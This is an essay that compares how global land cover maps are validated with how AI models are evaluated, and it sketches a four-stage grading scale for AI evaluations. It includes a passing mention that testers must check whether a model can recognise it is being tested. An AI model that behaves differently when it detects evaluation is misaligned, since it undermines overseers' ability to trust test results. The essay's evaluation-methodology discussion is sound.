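Stage 4 is difficult because a new version of a map often covers a new year, and by then some of the old reference labels are out of date. The Copernicus Global Land Service, a European programme that made yearly global maps for 2015 to 2019, has a validation sample of 21,752 sites. Reinterpreting them all every year would be slow and expensive.

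In 2021 Tsendbazar and colleagues proposed a method that takes less work. A program searches the satellite record for sample sites where the land has probably changed, and interpreters recheck those. They also recheck a random subset of the sample to see whether the program is missing changes. To assess how well the map shows change, the team adds temporary sites in the areas that changed. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend revisiting every site periodically, for example every five years.

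The sample's original strata come mainly from climate zones and population density, so they don't have to change whenever the map does.

### What map makers did

Tyukavina and colleagues graded 12 recent global land cover maps. Two had reached stage 4, and one more had reached it only for its forest layer. Four were at stage 3, two were on the border between stages 2 and 3, and three were at stage 2.

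Publishing the reference labels was less common. Only three of the 12 maps had fully public labels, and neither of the two maps at stage 4 was among them.

Some of the grades also look generous. The map GLC-FCS30 is at stage 3 although, according to the same table, its reference data are a compilation of existing datasets and not a probability sample. Another, FROM-GLC10, is at stage 2 even though its makers gave few details beyond an overall accuracy figure.

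Morales-Barquero and colleagues reviewed 282 mapping papers from 1998 to 2017 in the 2019 study that gave the earlier figure on kappa. Of these papers, 54% used probability sampling and only 14% reported a confidence interval for overall accuracy. Stehman and Foody found that the number of land cover articles with an accuracy assessment in one leading journal rose steeply over fifty years. But researchers also published far more maps over that time, so the rise doesn't show that a larger share of maps followed the advice.

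A newer group of map makers, who use deep learning, largely stopped using the traditional terms. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that can pick out patterns across groups of neighbouring pixels. *Accuracy Assessment in Convolutional Neural Network-Based Deep Learning Remote Sensing Studies* (Maxwell, Warner and Guillén, 2021) examined 103 deep learning studies in 100 randomly chosen papers from 2020. Only 2% reported "user's accuracy" or "producer's accuracy" by those names. Many reported the same quantities as precision and recall, so much of the change was only in vocabulary.

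The missing confusion matrices matter more. Only 17 studies printed a complete one, and only 4 of those matrices seemed to reflect how common each class really was. The other 13 had rescaled rows or columns, apparently to give every class equal weight.

This can make a poor map look excellent. Suppose a class covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, and the map finds 90 of them but also gives the label to 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. User's accuracy for the class is 90 / 585, or about 15%. In a matrix where each true class adds up to 100%, the row for that label contains 90% and 5%, and a reader who calculated user's accuracy from it would get 90 / 95, or about 95%.

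Sampling had held up better. About 41% of the studies seemed to use a probability sample, compared with 54% in the older review, though the two reviews may have applied different criteria.

The deep learning researchers, whose methods came from another field, also did some things better than traditional map makers. About a third of the studies tested the classifier in an entirely different area from its training area, which helps show how it will perform in a new region. Only 14% reported kappa, which traditional map makers had kept using despite decades of criticism.

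### Why map makers ignored good advice

Habit is part of the explanation. Researchers use the same data and measures as their peers so that they can compare results. Maxwell and colleagues trace the new vocabulary to computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Some of its standard datasets come with their own scoring code, and many contain labels for places that somebody picked deliberately. Researchers who use such a dataset can compare their results with those of colleagues, but they don't have a probability sample.

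Cost also affects whether maps are properly assessed. Cheap computing has made maps much easier to produce, but an expert still has to look at each sampled place to check them. Sialelli and colleagues say that because making maps seems easy, more and more are released without adequate validation. For some subjects, a proper assessment isn't feasible on any ordinary budget. Tree height is one example, because interpreters can't read it off an image the way they can recognise cropland.

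Keeping an assessment up to date costs money long after the map is finished. Tyukavina and colleagues name the lack of dedicated funding as a major obstacle to stage 4, and point out that the usual three-year research grant can't support a permanent reference dataset. The two maps that have fully reached stage 4 both come from European public programmes. Steady funding is a plausible explanation for their success, but twelve maps are too few to prove it.

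Journals may also require too little. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, a land cover map needs to reach at least stage 2 to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Researchers who can publish at stage 2 have little reason to go on to stage 3.

Sialelli and colleagues, who come from both satellite mapping and machine learning, published a guide in July 2026 that tries to bring the two traditions together. They suggest treating validation as shared infrastructure, with regularly updated public reference datasets that many projects can use. The European Union already has something similar in its LUCAS land survey, which made about 1.35 million observations at 650,000 places between 2006 and 2018.

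Sialelli and colleagues also want map makers to publish the map's values at the validation sites alongside the reference labels, so users can correct their own analyses for the map's errors. It's too early to tell whether the guide will change what people do.

### Where AI evaluation stands

AI benchmark makers report uncertainty about as rarely as map makers did. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The mapping figure of 14% is for a stricter requirement, a confidence interval for overall accuracy. AI is clearly behind mapping in sampling, because few of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part.

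The mapping figures come from a field with decades of published advice. AI evaluators are only now writing theirs, and all of it is voluntary so far. In January 2026 NIST released draft advice, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts of the advice: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

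Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, argues that accuracy is a necessary objective but not a sufficient one. It recommends that NIST make reliability a separate objective.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026.

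NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also excludes red-teaming and tests of AI agents, though it says that much of its advice applies to agents too. A government deciding whether a model is safe would most need guidance in these areas. On 24 November, NIST began to fill one of the gaps by asking for comments on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

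### A four-stage scale for AI

None of these documents appears to grade evaluations the way CEOS grades maps. A scale for AI might look like the following sketch, which no organisation has adopted.

| Stage | What the AI evaluation would involve |
|---|---|
| **1** | A score on tasks that somebody collected, with the model version, tools and computing budget stated |
| **2** | A random sample of tasks from a declared population, with a margin of error and a published method |
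| **3** | The same, plus measured error rates for the answer key or judge, separate results for important groups, and an outside organisation that can inspect the tasks and answers |
| **4** | A stage 3 assessment that evaluators repeat for every new version of the system, including changes to its safeguards or tools |

Most current benchmarks would be at stage 1. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, would be at this stage because no step in choosing its tasks was random. METR's time horizons would be too, because continuing to test new models doesn't make the tasks a random sample. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT use would come close to stage 2 because it used randomly drawn past conversations.

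A grade would have to apply to a particular claim, not to a model. Suppose a tester draws 100 tasks at random from a list of known software weaknesses and concludes that a model can exploit at least 46% of the weaknesses on that list. That conclusion could reach stage 3. The claim that the same model can't help with a serious cyberattack would stay at stage 1 however many tasks the tester used, because nobody can list all the tools and prompts that attackers might try. A developer that advertised a "stage 3 model" would encourage people to confuse the two claims.

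### Do models change too fast?

A careful assessment of an AI model can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Map assessors have a similar problem with maps that update continuously. Dynamic World, for example, adds new land cover data in near real time, but its makers haven't updated its validation.

AI testers have one advantage over map assessors in that tasks with fixed answers need little new labelling, at least until the questions leak into training data. Reference labels for maps go out of date as the land changes, but the right answer to a mathematics problem is the same for every model.

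Written answers do need fresh grading, but testers could borrow the idea of partial revisits. Suppose experts judged 400 of an old model's 500 answers (80%) to be good. A new version answers the same 500 requests, and a program finds that 150 of its answers differ in substance from the old ones. The experts grade only those 150 and find 120 good, up from 110 for the old answers to the same requests.

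If they stopped there, the new version would seem to have improved to 82%. But they also grade a random 70 of the other 350 answers and find that 2 have gone from good to bad. Each of the 70 stands for 5 answers, so about 10 have probably got worse without the program noticing. The estimate goes back to 80%, after 220 gradings instead of 500. (The numbers are invented, and an estimate based on two cases is rough.)

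For each new model, testers still have to check the LLM judge's error rates and whether the model can recognise a test. A developer that releases a model every two months would therefore need permanent evaluation staff and a standing sample of tasks, much as Copernicus has for its maps. Until the new version has been assessed, it should not carry the old version's grade.

### What about dangerous test questions?

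Publishing every question and answer from a test on biological weapons would be reckless. The mapping guidelines allow for a milder version of this problem. If privacy or ownership rules forbid revealing a field plot's exact location, assessors should still share the data without the coordinates.

For a dangerous-capability test, the evaluators could publish how they chose the tasks, how many there were, how often two experts agreed on the grading, and the results for each broad category. They could also publish a few harmless examples. Even the category results may need care, since a table showing that a model is especially good at one step of making a weapon could help an attacker.

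Readers would then have to trust someone else to find the broken questions. That's why stage 3 of the sketch requires an outside organisation to inspect the tasks, but doesn't require anyone to publish them. CEOS has graded maps at stages 3 and 4 without public reference labels. The sketch is stricter than the CEOS scale in one respect. At CEOS stage 3, the only independent check may be peer review of the published paper, and reviewers may not see individual labels.

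### Who controls access?

This is the hardest objection to answer. Anyone who can download a map can check it at a random sample of places without asking its makers. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues, which found substantial differences in how well several global maps show fine detail.

Outsiders can test a public AI model too, but only in the form the developer offers. They need the developer's help to test it with its safeguards off, to examine it before release, or to draw a random sample of real conversations. Even NIST's new testing programme, which uses hidden data, is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

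In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access, with limits on what they can publish. The effect of these limits depends on their form. Removing a trade secret does little harm if the report shows where something was removed and the evaluators can say whether it affects their conclusions. Delays can be worse. Suppose favourable reports come out within a month and critical ones take six months, while the developer replaces its model every four months. Every critical report would then describe a model already replaced, and readers would see only favourable reports about the current one.

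Evaluators could make this kind of selection visible by announcing the model, question and planned publication date of each assessment before it starts. Everyone would then know if a report failed to appear. Under the mapping guidelines, assessors should account for every site they didn't visit, which applies the same principle on a smaller scale. Announcements wouldn't help if a developer refused access from the start.

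Customers may have more influence than guideline writers. The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that sets requirements for climate data, calls for an independent accuracy assessment of any land cover product used for its purposes. A government department buying an AI system could likewise require a stage 3 assessment in the contract and let the evaluators publish without the seller's approval. The department would probably have to pay for the assessment, directly or through a higher price.
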